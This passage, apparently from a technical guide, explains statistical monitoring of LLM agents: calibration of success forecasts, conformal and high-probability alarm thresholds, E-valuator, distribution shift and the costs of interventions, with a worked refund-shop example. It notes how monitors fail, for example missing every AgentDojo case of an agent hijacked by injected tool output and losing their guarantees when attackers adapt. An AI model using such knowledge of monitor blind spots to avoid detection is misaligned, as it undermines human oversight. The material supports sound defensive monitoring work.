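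### Scoring forecasts along the way

An operator can avoid the multiplication by asking the agent, at every step, for the chance that the whole run will succeed. Lin and colleagues propose a measure of how well calibrated such forecasts are, called trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). A checkpoint is any point in a run where there is a forecast. The calculation goes as follows:

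1. Label every checkpoint with the final outcome of its run.
2. Sort the checkpoints into bins by forecast, such as 0.8 to 0.9.
3. In each bin, take the gap between the average forecast and the share of checkpoints whose runs succeeded.
4. Average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of checkpoints.

Suppose 60 checkpoints have an average forecast of 0.85 and 65% of them belong to successful runs, while another 40 have an average forecast of 0.35 and 40% belong to successful runs. The gaps between forecast and success rate are 0.20 and 0.05, so the TC-ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14. The measure uses only final outcomes as labels, so individual steps don't need labels. It works for any source of forecasts, including a separate program.

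The weakness of the TC-ECE is that errors in opposite directions can cancel. For example, an agent might always forecast 0.6 when the success rate is 80% among runs at step 1 and 40% among an equal number of runs at step 6. The TC-ECE is then zero, although the forecast is wrong by 0.2 at both steps. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the signed difference between the average forecast and the success rate (forecast minus success rate) for each step.

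### Agents grow too confident late in a run

The test covered the two ALFWorld agents and two agents that answered 300 HotpotQA questions by searching for facts, with at most six steps each. A positive gap in this table means overconfidence.

| Agent | TC-ECE | Gap early in the run | Gap late in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, HotpotQA | 0.125 | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 0.248 | +0.25 | +0.61 |
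| Qwen3.5 9B, ALFWorld | 0.209 | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ALFWorld | 0.650 | +0.30 | +0.83 |

All four became more overconfident as the run went on, though the late figure for Gemini rests on only 13 checkpoints. This is probably because successful runs tend to finish early, so most runs still going near the limit end in failure, and the agents don't lower their forecasts enough. Qwen2.5 32B went from underconfident to strongly overconfident, which its TC-ECE of 0.125 doesn't show. Correcting its forecasts with a single curve fitted to all the checkpoints reduced the TC-ECE to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged.

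The researchers also compared the forecasts with a baseline that used only the step number. On ALFWorld, the baseline had an AUROC of 0.76 for Qwen's runs and 0.77 for Llama's, compared with 0.53 and 0.29 for the agents' forecasts. Llama's forecasts were worse than guessing because they tended to be higher for runs that failed than for runs that succeeded. On HotpotQA, where most runs had about three steps, the step number was much less informative. Gemini's forecasts ranked runs better than the baseline did, but for Qwen2.5 32B the difference was too small to be sure of.

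The baseline is a fair test of the forecasts but wouldn't make a good monitor. It gives every run at step 30 the same score, so an employee couldn't use it to choose which of those runs to look at.

### Training an agent to forecast its own outcome

A team that controls the model can train it to make better forecasts of how a run will end. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had Qwen2.5 7B attempt each task six times and rewarded the forecast at every step according to how the attempt ended. The main reward was 1 minus the forecast's Brier score, which is highest on average when the model states the true probability.

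On ALFWorld, this reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering the success rate. The AUROC over the first three steps rose by between 0.05 and 0.10, depending on the version of the reward, compared with 0.02 for a model trained only to use the right format. The trained agent mostly learned to recognise the tasks it would fail. It was much worse at predicting which of several attempts at the same task would succeed.

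Hathidara also trained the agent on recorded runs from three environments. The AUROC of its forecasts rose from about 0.5 to 0.68 on ALFWorld, 0.72 on a set of text adventures and 0.85 on simulated online shopping. A simple predictor that used only step number and output length scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, beating the trained agent on the first two. Unlike the untrained model's forecasts, the trained agent's stayed above chance after Hathidara removed the influence of step number and length, so they contained some other information.

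### Predicting success from the whole run

Another approach is to leave the agent alone and train a small separate model on its record. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, call their version Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC). It turns the token log-probabilities of an entire run into 48 numbers of four kinds:

- **Dynamics, 19 numbers.** How confidence changes from one step to the next, such as the largest sudden drop.
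- **Position, 14 numbers.** How confident the model was in the first and last steps.
- **Stability, 10 numbers.** How much confidence varies within a step.
- **Structure, 5 numbers.** The number of steps and how many tokens each contains.

A logistic regression, which works like a linear probe, converts these into a probability of success. It learns the weights from a few hundred runs with known outcomes. A version that drops the less useful numbers usually did best, and these are its results on three of the eight benchmarks:

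| Benchmark | AUROC: stated confidence | AUROC: last step's token probabilities | AUROC: HTC | Calibration error: stated confidence | Calibration error: HTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.03 |

HTC improves calibration more than ranking, but calibration is also easier to improve. The agents seem to have failed most of Humanity's Last Exam, so a program that gave every run the same low probability of success would also have a small calibration error there. The AUROC of 0.64 is a better measure of how well HTC separates runs that succeed from runs that fail.

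When Zhang and colleagues combined 3,446 runs from seven benchmarks, the AUROC rose to 0.84, or 0.78 with the five structure numbers alone. Some of the rise probably comes from mixing easy benchmarks with very hard ones, so the results for single benchmarks are a safer guide for a team whose requests are fairly similar.

HTC's ranking of runs often carries over to new tasks, but its probabilities may become inaccurate. After training on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, it ranked runs on Humanity's Last Exam as well as a version trained on that exam, but its calibration error was 0.50, compared with 0.03 for that version. A version trained on seven benchmarks was better calibrated on GAIA, a held-out set of tasks for general assistants, than one trained on GAIA itself (calibration error of 0.12 against 0.14), though its AUROC was lower (0.65 against 0.69). A shop could start with a general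 version, but would need to check the probabilities against its own refunds before relying on them.

*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) independently compared HTC with simpler and more complex methods on three kinds of coding task and three open-weight models. HTC had AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.80, higher than averaged token probabilities in all nine combinations of task and model. Methods that read hidden activations did better still. One of them, which averages the activations from the end of each action and feeds the result to a probe, had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84.

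Mammen and colleagues ran each task only once per model, so they couldn't measure within-task AUROC, which is how well a probe's scores separate successful from failed runs of the same task. It was close to 0.5, or chance, for the activation probes that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested. Mammen and colleagues' probes may therefore have mainly learned which tasks are hard. If so, a shop could still use them to send difficult requests to an employee, but not to choose between two attempts at the same refund.

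HTC also relies heavily on the last step, so it is better suited to a final check before the answer goes out than to an early warning. *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes a predictor, Precog-RM, with one version trained on unfinished runs. This version predicts an outcome only when its confidence in success or failure is at least 90%. On two tool-use benchmarks, it made early predictions in 45% and 37% of runs, and 84% and 90% of those predictions were correct. Stopping runs at those points would save 20% and 16% of all steps. A live system would save fewer steps, because runs predicted to succeed would still have to finish.

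### When the parts contradict each other

Some systems split a question between several models instead of several steps. Each model's probability can then be reasonable on its own but inconsistent with the others. For example, one component of the refund assistant might put the chance that a refund is due at 0.6, while another puts the chance that it is not due at 0.6. These probabilities add up to 1.2 instead of 1.

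Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, measures such contradictions with the compositional residual, the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest set that obeys the rules of probability. The nearest pair here is 0.5 and 0.5, so each number moves by 0.1 and the residual is √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.14. When exactly one of a list of options must be true, subtracting an equal share of the excess over 1 from each probability usually gives the nearest set. In one example, four models each estimated the chance that the largest IPO of an American AI start-up in 2026 would come from a different part of the industry. Their answers added up to 2.50, which gives a residual of 0.75.

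An operator can use the residual in three ways:

- **Log it**, and show large values to a person.
- **Repair the probabilities** by replacing them with the nearest consistent set, which takes about a millisecond.
- **Abstain or escalate** when the residual exceeds a threshold.

Kotawala tested this on 1,876 groups of related forecasting questions, assigning each question at random to one of four models. Contradictions appeared in 94% of the groups where exactly one option had to be true. With stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, they appeared in 98% of such groups, but the average residual fell from 0.118 to 0.072. Repairing the probabilities made the forecasts slightly more accurate, lowering the Brier score by 0.018. Random assignment probably exaggerates the problem. In a small test with 20 groups, letting a model choose which model answered each question halved the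 average residual, though every group still contained a contradiction.

The evidence for escalation is weaker. Kotawala reports that a threshold of 0.15 catches 91% of harmful cases with a false-alarm rate of 3%, where harm means the betting losses that the repair would have avoided. But the paper also gives an AUROC of 0.775 for predicting those losses, while those two rates imply an AUROC of at least 0.88. The rates fit another definition of harm in the paper, which is based on squared error and depends almost directly on the residual.

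The method also requires someone to specify in advance how the probabilities should relate to each other, which is easy for "due" and "not due" but hard for free-form conversations between agents. Consistent probabilities can still be wrong. If both components mistakenly read the clothing policy and answer 0.95 and 0.05, the residual is zero and the customer gets the refund.

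## How is a score turned into an alarm with a known error rate?

Turning a score into an alarm requires a threshold. If the refund shop picks one by judgment alone, it won't know how often the monitor will interrupt a refund that was going fine. It can instead use a method that sets the threshold to keep the false-alarm rate below a target such as 5%. Such methods work with any diagnostic, but they need a calibration set of good past runs, and future runs have to resemble those runs.

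### Repeated checks add up

A monitor that checks an agent after every step can raise a false alarm at each one. Suppose each check of a good run has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent. A good run's chance of getting through 20 steps without an alarm is then 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the monitor interrupts 64% of good 20-step runs.

| Checks per run | Good runs with a false alarm |
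|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% |
| 10 | 40.1% |
| 20 | 64.2% |

These figures come from Gao (2026), who tested in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* whether activation probes make usable alarms for agents. Real checks are rarely independent, because a harmless but unusual run may look odd at every step, so the shop can't calculate the false-alarm rate per run from the rate per step alone. With a 5% rate at each of 20 steps, the rate per run could be as low as 5% if the same runs trigger all the false alarms, or as high as 100% if no run triggers more than one.

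The shop also has to decide what counts as one run. If its program retries a failed refund up to ten times, the monitor has up to ten chances to raise a false alarm about the same customer. Gao groups repeated attempts at a task for this reason.

One remedy is to divide the allowed error rate among the steps. With 20 steps, each gets 0.25%, and the total can't exceed 5%. If some runs raise false alarms at more than one step, the total falls below 5% and the thresholds are stricter than necessary. Setting a threshold for a rate as low as 0.25% also takes at least 399 good runs.

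It is usually better to represent each good run by its highest, most suspicious score. A run with step scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3 counts as 0.4, because it sets off an alarm only if the threshold is below 0.4. If 95% of good runs have a highest score below the threshold, the monitor interrupts the other 5%, regardless of how many steps the runs take or how the steps depend on each other. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), which studies generators that refine their output over many steps, proves that both remedies keep the false-alarm rate for the whole run within the target.

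### Why 4 of 99 good runs may be flagged

The shop can't see all good runs, only the ones in its calibration set. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Conformal Risk Control*, corrects for this. For false alarms, the shop picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

(flagged good runs + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of good runs in the calibration set and α is the target. With 99 good runs and a target of 5%, the number flagged plus one can be at most 5, so at most 4 runs may be flagged.

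The proof is short:

1. Take the highest score from each of the 99 runs and set the threshold at the fifth highest of these. Four runs score above it.
2. A new good run arrives. If it comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking of all the runs.
3. It scores above the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, and the chance of that is 5 in 100.

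Step 2 relies on exchangeability, which means that every order of the 100 runs is equally likely. The diagnostic doesn't have to be accurate, and its scores don't have to follow a bell curve.

The "+ 1" counts the new run and matters most when the calibration set is small. With 20 good runs, a threshold that flags one of them gives a new good run a 2 in 21 chance of an alarm, or 9.5%, not the 5% that 1 in 20 would suggest. Under the formula, the shop's threshold may flag none of the 20, which lowers the chance to 1 in 21, or 4.8%. With fewer than 19 good runs, no usable threshold meets a 5% target.

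*ConformalGuard* (2026) compared a conformal threshold with more common methods on language models that screen email for phishing, with a target false-alarm rate of 1%. The other methods missed the target by about 1.2 percentage points on average and overshot it by 3 points with Claude. The conformal threshold stayed within the target on test emails from the same source as the calibration set.

Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that the method also works for any other bounded loss that can only fall as the threshold gets stricter. One example is the average delay to good refunds, if there is a maximum delay. A shop with enough failed runs could instead limit the share of failures it misses, but it would then have no guarantee about false alarms.

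### On average, or almost always?

The 5% false-alarm rate in conformal risk control is an average over the calibration sets the shop might have collected, but the shop has only one. With 99 independent good runs, the threshold's true false-alarm rate has a 44% chance of being above 5% and a 9% chance of being above 8%. Huang and colleagues used this kind of average guarantee for their agent monitor, which is one reason its false-alarm rates on test runs varied around the 10% target.

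In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated the simplest way to set a threshold, which is to flag at most 5% of the good cases in the data. Across 1,000 simulated datasets, only about half of the thresholds had a true false-alarm rate below 5%.

A stricter proposed standard requires the true false-alarm rate to be below the target with high probability, such as 95%. The most cautious threshold is the highest score among n good runs. For a target of 5%, this threshold is too low only if all n runs came from the least suspicious 95% of good runs, which has probability 0.95ⁿ. That probability is 5% or less when n is at least 59.

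| Limit on false alarms | Confidence | Good runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 29 |
| 5% | 90% | 45 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |

(Tong and colleagues' text swaps the 29 and the 45.)

At these minimums, the shop can't flag any good runs. With 99 good runs and a 5% limit, the stricter rule lets it flag one, compared with four under the average guarantee. The stricter rule's higher threshold will also miss more failures. The relative difference shrinks as the set grows. In one of Gao's tests, with 372 good cases, the stricter rule allowed 11 flags, and the average rule would have allowed 17.

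In another test, on web tasks, Gao had only 23 independent good cases, too few to set even a 10% limit on false alarms, so the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao reports this as an abstention rather than a false-alarm rate of zero, because a monitor that was switched off would also have a rate of zero.

### A low false-alarm rate can come with few detections

None of these guarantees covers how many failures the monitor will catch. Gao set thresholds at 95% confidence for several monitors with high AUROCs. A monitor for high-stakes messages had an AUROC of 0.957 and detected 64% of those messages at the 5% setting. A monitor that predicted refusals had an AUROC of 0.935 and detected 72%.

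The worst result came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether text hidden in a tool's output can hijack an agent. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 on single runs but detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the attacker's instructions. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, but a monitor with a tight false-alarm limit raises alarms only on the highest scores. A few harmless runs with very high scores can push the threshold above the scores of nearly all the attacks while barely changing the AUROC.

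AUROC also doesn't measure when the alarm sounds. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, trained probes to predict when a model was about to get stuck repeating itself. They set each threshold so that 5% of healthy validation responses would raise an alarm, then recorded whether the first alarm on a failing response came before the repetition began. On one model, the probes at every layer had an AUROC above 0.96, but the best layer's probe flagged seven times as large a share of the last 256 tokens before the repetition as the worst layer's.

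The median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the repetition started on two of the three models, and after it started on the third. A rule that flagged any response that reached the length limit had a nearly perfect AUROC, but it fired only once generation was over. A team that wants early warnings should therefore compare how early monitors fire at a fixed false-alarm rate.

### Why a calibrated probability isn't enough

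Even with a calibrated score, an alarm that triggers whenever the predicted chance of success falls below 1% can interrupt far more than 1% of successful runs. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. In a version with 100,000 runs, 99,000 score 0.005 and 1,000 score 0.5. Because the scores are calibrated, 495 runs in the first group succeed and 500 in the second. The alarm stops every run in the first group, including 495 of the 995 successful runs, so the false-alarm rate is about 50%.

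The calibrated score gives the share of *flagged* runs that are good, whereas the false-alarm rate is the share of *good* runs that get flagged. The false-alarm rate depends on how common good runs are.

### How E-valuator adds up evidence

A single threshold on the worst score ignores the rest of the run. E-valuator uses the whole sequence of scores. It starts with a verifier, such as a judge model, that scores the run after each step. It then asks how much more typical the scores so far are of failing runs than of successful ones:

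M = (probability of these scores in a failing run) ÷ (probability of these scores in a successful run)

Suppose a verifier labels each step either "doubtful" or "fine". It calls 60% of steps doubtful in failing runs and 20% in successful runs. M starts at 1. If the steps are independent, each "doubtful" multiplies M by a density ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3, and each "fine" multiplies it by 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5.

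| Step | Verdict | Multiply by | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doubtful | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Fine | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | Doubtful | 3 | 4.5 |
| 4 | Doubtful | 3 | 13.5 |
| 5 | Doubtful | 3 | 40.5 |

For a 5% false-alarm limit, the alarm sounds when M reaches 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20, which happens here at step 5. As with CUSUM, several mildly suspicious steps can together trigger an alarm.

The threshold of 20 comes from Ville's inequality, published in 1939. In a successful run, a step is doubtful 20% of the time and fine 80% of the time, so each step multiplies M by 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1 on average. M therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays a fair game without borrowing. Suppose the gambler stops at $20 and has probability q of getting there. The gambler's average money is then at least 20q dollars, and a fair game can't raise that average above $1, so q is at most 5%. This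 limit holds for any number of rounds, so the shop can check M after every step of a run of any length without splitting the 5% allowed for false alarms among the checks. Statisticians call a running measure of evidence with this property an e-process. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) uses the same rule to decide when a system that generates and checks answers has enough evidence to release one.

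Real verifier scores depend on earlier ones, and nobody knows their exact probabilities. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore learn the ratio from labelled runs. They train a small classifier (a logistic regression) for each step to estimate g, the chance of success given the scores so far. With π as the overall share of runs that succeed, Bayes' rule gives

M = (1 − g) ÷ g × π ÷ (1 − π)

If 80% of the shop's runs succeed and the classifier gives this run a 30% chance of success after three steps, M is (0.7 ÷ 0.3) × (0.8 ÷ 0.2) ≈ 9.3.

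A learned ratio is only approximate, so the game is no longer exactly fair and a threshold of 20 may be too low. E-valuator therefore trains the classifiers on half of the labelled runs. It then sets the threshold by applying the high-probability rule to the highest M from each successful run in the other half. These calibration runs provide the false-alarm guarantee, while the density ratio helps catch more failures.

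In the experiments, a 5% target meant aiming for 4.5% with 99.5% confidence, which requires 116 successful runs in the second half alone. Sadhuka and colleagues found that a few hundred labelled runs were enough, though the results varied more with 100.

### What E-valuator gained on six datasets

The tests covered three mathematics datasets (GSM8K, MATH and AIME) and three question-answering ones (HotpotQA, MedQA and MMLU-Pro). Two tool-using agents and Claude Sonnet 4 did the tasks. The verifiers were fairly weak, with average AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.70. E-valuator kept false alarms within the target on all six datasets and detected at least as many failures as any other method that did so. These are the results for HotpotQA with a 40% target:

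| Method | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's probability, used directly | 60% | 84% |
| Density ratio with a version of Ville's threshold | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Single high-probability threshold on the verifier's score | 12% | 36% |

A 40% target is far too loose for a shop, but it makes the differences easy to see. The single threshold used less than a third of its error budget, possibly because the verifier, Claude Haiku 3.5, wrote its probabilities as text. Models often write round numbers, so many runs may have had the same score, and a threshold can't separate tied runs.

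E-valuator can also save tokens by stopping runs that are likely to fail. On MATH, it kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens. The other methods needed more than 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy. Skipping 16% of the problems at random would have kept about 84% of the accuracy with about 84% of the tokens, so the gain on MATH is small. The best result, on one dataset, was 90% of the accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

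### Is a single threshold good enough?

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, workshop paper, July 2026) compares E-valuator with a single threshold on the verifier's score. The threshold is set by conformal risk control in one version and by a high-probability rule in another. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral 7B attempted MATH problems, and a separate 7-billion-parameter verifier, trained to judge mathematical reasoning, scored each step. The monitors were also tested on two sets of harmful conversations.

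The single thresholds were competitive with E-valuator. On MATH, the high-probability version of the single threshold detected about as many wrong solutions as E-valuator with its calibrated threshold. The single thresholds detected the most harmful conversations in one dataset, and E-valuator detected the most in the other. A variant of E-valuator that relied on Ville's inequality detected the most errors on MATH at strict targets, but it exceeded its false-alarm limit for Mistral at the 5% and 10% targets. This confirms that the learned ratio is not accurate enough to use without calibration.

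The single thresholds also raised their alarms earlier, about halfway through a wrong solution on average. Sadhuka and colleagues found that E-valuator stopped failing runs sooner, but the two teams measured speed differently. Schirmer and colleagues averaged only over the failures each monitor caught, so a monitor that catches extra failures late looks slower. Sadhuka and colleagues averaged over failing runs in general, which makes a monitor that misses many failures look slower. Sadhuka and colleagues also used an older verifier for mathematics. With a good verifier, a team could reasonably start with one threshold, which is simpler and needs no classifiers.

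The choice of score made more difference than the choice of method. With a 30% false-alarm target on Mistral's solutions, monitors that used the external verifier detected more than 90% of wrong answers. Monitors that scored each step by Mistral's own log-probability for its least likely token detected about 50%, compared with 30% for random alarms at the target rate.

### Most alarms are false when failures are rare

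A monitor can meet its target and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a shop handles 1,000 refunds and 20 go wrong. A monitor with a 70% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 14 of the 20 bad refunds and about 49 of the 980 good ones, so about 49 of its 63 alarms would be false.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing runs | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Good runs | 49 | 931 | 980 |
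| Total | 63 | 937 | 1,000 |

Only 14 of the 63 alarms (22%) are correct. Detecting all 20 failures would raise this share to 29%. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% while still detecting 14 failures would raise it to 59%. When failures are rare, reducing false alarms usually raises this share more than detecting extra failures does.

Published monitors have the same problem:

- *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. If 2% of runs are attacks, it raises 12.2 false alarms for every correct one at a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks.
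- *HALLMARK* (2026) tested tools that look for made-up references in papers. If 2% of references are fake, only 4% of those GPT-5.1 flags are really fake, which is twice as good as picking references at random.
- *ConformalGuard* gives an example in which a 1% false-alarm rate sends 500 legitimate emails to analysts every day.

A change in the failure rate changes each monitor's share of correct alarms but not how monitors rank by that share. The ranking depends on the ratio of each monitor's detection rate to its false-alarm rate, which is 14 in the shop's case. A team can therefore choose between monitors on a benchmark where half the cases are bad, but it needs its own failure rate to predict what share of its alarms will be correct.

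MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, had this problem with the judge models that review its products. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues report in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) that a second judge did not confirm 94% of 140,000 recorded failures. The team rewrote the grading instructions to count only clear failures, chose the best judge model for each check, and for most checks had the same judge grade each case up to five times. A case reached the main review queue only if it failed every time. The share of flags that were correct rose from 0.6% (24 of 4,002) to 49% (43 of 88).

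Those counts match the flag rates on a synthetic benchmark of 2,482 cases, so the improvement on live traffic may differ. The new settings also caught all 570 severe failures in a test set, but the team had deliberately made those failures obvious, and subtler ones may now pass more easily.

### When future runs don't resemble the calibration set

All these guarantees assume that new good runs come from the same source as the calibration runs, and the high-probability ones also need the runs to be independent. Attackers who adapt to the monitor can break the same-source assumption, and so can an update to the agent. Dubey's monitor, for example, flagged most of another model's healthy runs. On AgentDojo, Gao set thresholds to limit the false-alarm rate to 10%, but the rates on the test cases were 19% to 20%. Gao calculated that, for one monitor, a rate this high would occur less than 0.2%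 of the time if the calibration and test cases had come from the same source.

A monitor can also have a low false-alarm rate overall but a high one for a particular group. At Gao's 5% setting, one monitor flagged 2.7% of all good AgentDojo cases but 14% of those that involved the messaging tool Slack. The shop might likewise interrupt disputed refunds much more often than routine ones. It could set a separate threshold for disputes, but would then need enough good runs involving disputes to calibrate it.

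The monitor's output sometimes shows that the assumption has failed, even though the formulas don't. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) used a method that lists every label the model rates as plausible enough. These lists should rarely be empty, but 96% to 100% of them were when the data came from a different source. An operator could see this without knowing any correct answers. The shop can likewise watch its alarm rate. It expects alarms on about 6% of refunds, so a jump to 40% means that either the refunds or the agent has changed.

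The most direct remedy is to recalibrate on recent runs. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) set thresholds for checking agents' tool calls, with an error budget of 2%. When attacks no longer appeared word for word in the calls, the error rate under the old threshold rose to 4.8% on average and 60% in the worst case. Recalibration brought it down to 0.06% or less. Not every change pushes the error rate over budget, since the same method stayed within its budget in all 24 tests on tools it hadn't seen before.

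If only the mix of cases has changed, the shop can reweight its calibration runs. Suppose 20% of those runs were disputes, but 40% of current refunds are. Each disputed run then counts as 2 runs and each routine one as 0.75. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) recommends this for mild changes. Reweighting won't work if the disputes themselves have changed.

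A threshold can also change after each outcome. Adaptive conformal inference makes it a little stricter or looder depending on whether the last prediction held. *Green SARC* (2026) applied this method to a system that limits the cost and carbon emissions of agents. The predicted upper limits were meant to hold 90% of the time. After a switch from short conversations to long ones, the fixed limits held 98.8% of the time, so the system was turning away work it could have accepted. With adaptive limits, the rate returned to 90.0%.

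Updating the threshold automatically is risky if the updates include failed runs. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested a robot monitor that updates its threshold after each episode. Failures tend to have high scores, so including them raises the threshold and the monitor misses more failures. In one set of simulated tasks, when the updates used every episode, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.5%, but the monitor flagged only 29% of failures. When the updates used only successful episodes, it flagged 94% of failures, with false alarms on 8% of successful episodes. Even this version had false-alarm rates of 19% to 37% when several changes happened together and failures became common. It also requires a record of which runs succeeded, and the shop may not find that out until a customer complains or someone checks the accounts.

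## What should happen after an alarm, and does it help?

An alarm can prevent a wrong refund decision only if the shop responds to it effectively. The shop's program can respond by itself or wait for an employee, and the best response depends on what went wrong. If the program retried the headphone request, for example, the model would probably use the clothing policy again and give the same wrong answer.

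### What the shop can do

| Action | Cost | Can fix | Can't fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry the last step | One or more model calls | Timeouts, malformed tool calls, unlucky random draws | Errors the model makes every time |
| Search again with other words | A search and a new answer | Missing or badly ranked passages | A policy that isn't in the document store |
| Abstain | A request left unanswered | Nothing, but the customer doesn't get a wrong answer | The customer's problem |
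| Roll back to an earlier step | Every step since then | A mistake that spoiled later steps | Effects outside the system, such as a payment |
| Switch to a stronger model | A higher price per token | Reasoning that is too hard for the first model | Wrong or missing data |
| Pause for approval | Staff time and a delay | Any error the reviewer notices | Errors the reviewer overlooks |
| Stop the run | The work done so far | Loops and runaway bills | The customer's problem |

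The agent can also ask the customer a question. Lin and colleagues point out that this helps when a request is ambiguous, but not when the agent lacks a fact that the user doesn't know either. A customer can say which of two orders they mean, but probably can't say which returns policy applies.

Lin and colleagues argue that passing a case to someone else tends to be most useful before the agent does something it can't undo, such as sending an email. For the shop, that means checking the run just before the agent calls the payment tool.

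### Is the action worth its cost?

The shop should act on an alarm when the expected gain is larger than the cost:

chance the alarm is right × chance the action rescues the run × value of a rescued run > cost of the action

In the previous section's example, 22% of alarms were right. Suppose a repair succeeds 45% of the time, a rescued run is worth $20 and a rerun costs $1. The expected gain per alarm is 0.22 × 0.45 × $20 = $1.98, or $0.98 after subtracting the cost of the rerun. A human review that always succeeds has a larger expected gain, 0.22 × $20 = $4.40, but if it costs $10, it loses $5.60 per alarm on average.

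Human review is more worthwhile when mistakes cost more. If a review has a 22% chance of rescuing a run, a $10 review breaks even when a rescued run is worth about $45. If a wrong headphone refund costs the shop the full $80, a review saves an expected $17.60, which is more than its $10 cost.

This calculation assumes that acting on a false alarm does no harm. If a rerun ruins 10% of the good runs it touches, the shop loses another 0.78 × 0.10 × $20 = $1.56 per alarm, since 78% of alarms are false. That loss is more than the $0.98 it was gaining.

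A similar rule applies to abstaining, which Lin and colleagues trace to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. If a wrong answer costs $20 and sending the customer to the support queue costs $4, the system should abstain whenever the chance of a wrong answer is above 4 ÷ 20, or 20%. The rule only works if the score is calibrated.

### Telling the agent which check failed

The 45% comes from a repair experiment by Dubey that used two of the exact checks from the agent section, the recomputed total and the required calls. The program took 55 wrong runs that had failed a check, returned each to the last step where the agent had gathered facts, and let the agent continue from there. Dubey repeated this three times with each kind of message to the agent.

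| Message after the rollback | Failures recovered | Model calls per recovery | p-value against no message |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain resampling) | 16% | 14.7 | – |
| Which check failed, without values | 45% | 6.4 | 0.0005 |
| A general instruction to check again | 36% | 5.8 | 0.035 |
| What the check found, with values | 36% | 8.1 | 0.019 |
| The finding and an instruction to use the calculator | 28% | 7.2 | 0.17 |

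Plain resampling is the right baseline, because some failures go away when the model tries again. Dubey compared five policies with this baseline (the fifth, called "adaptive", recovered 21%). Making five comparisons raises the probability of getting at least one p-value below 0.05 by chance, so the Bonferroni correction divides the limit by five, to 0.01. Only the policy of naming the failed check meets the corrected limit.

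The values helped surprisingly little. In 26 of the 55 cases, the message with values contained the correct total, and the agents still recovered no more often. However, Dubey tested each policy only against resampling, so the gap between 45% and 36% could be chance.

Over all 120 runs, naming the failed check raised the success rate from 52% to 73% and added about one model call per run. It corrected 25 runs that would otherwise have failed. It could not have made a correct run fail, because the checks raised no false alarms and so no correct run was rolled back.

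In a smaller test, the statistical monitor's alarms triggered the repairs instead. The test had 25 live runs, five for each of five kinds of injected fault. Retrying fixed only goal drift, in four of its five runs. When a tool is broken, a retry gets the same broken result. The alarms still helped with loops, because the program could end them after 10 steps instead of 30.

### When a warning ruins a good run

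Most monitors raise false alarms, and the harm these do to good runs can outweigh the benefit of rescuing failing ones. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict whether an agent would fail. Its AUROC was 0.94 on held-out data. When the predicted chance of failure passed 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning.

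They tried both responses with and without calibrating the scores. These are the success rates without intervention and with the best of the four versions:

| Agent's model | HotpotQA, alone | HotpotQA, best version | ALFWorld, alone | ALFWorld, best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 16.1% | 16.6% |

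MiniMax-M2.1 lost about 26 percentage points on questions it could mostly answer by itself. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent often already had the right answer. After a rollback, it would abandon that answer, start an unnecessary search and set off more alarms.

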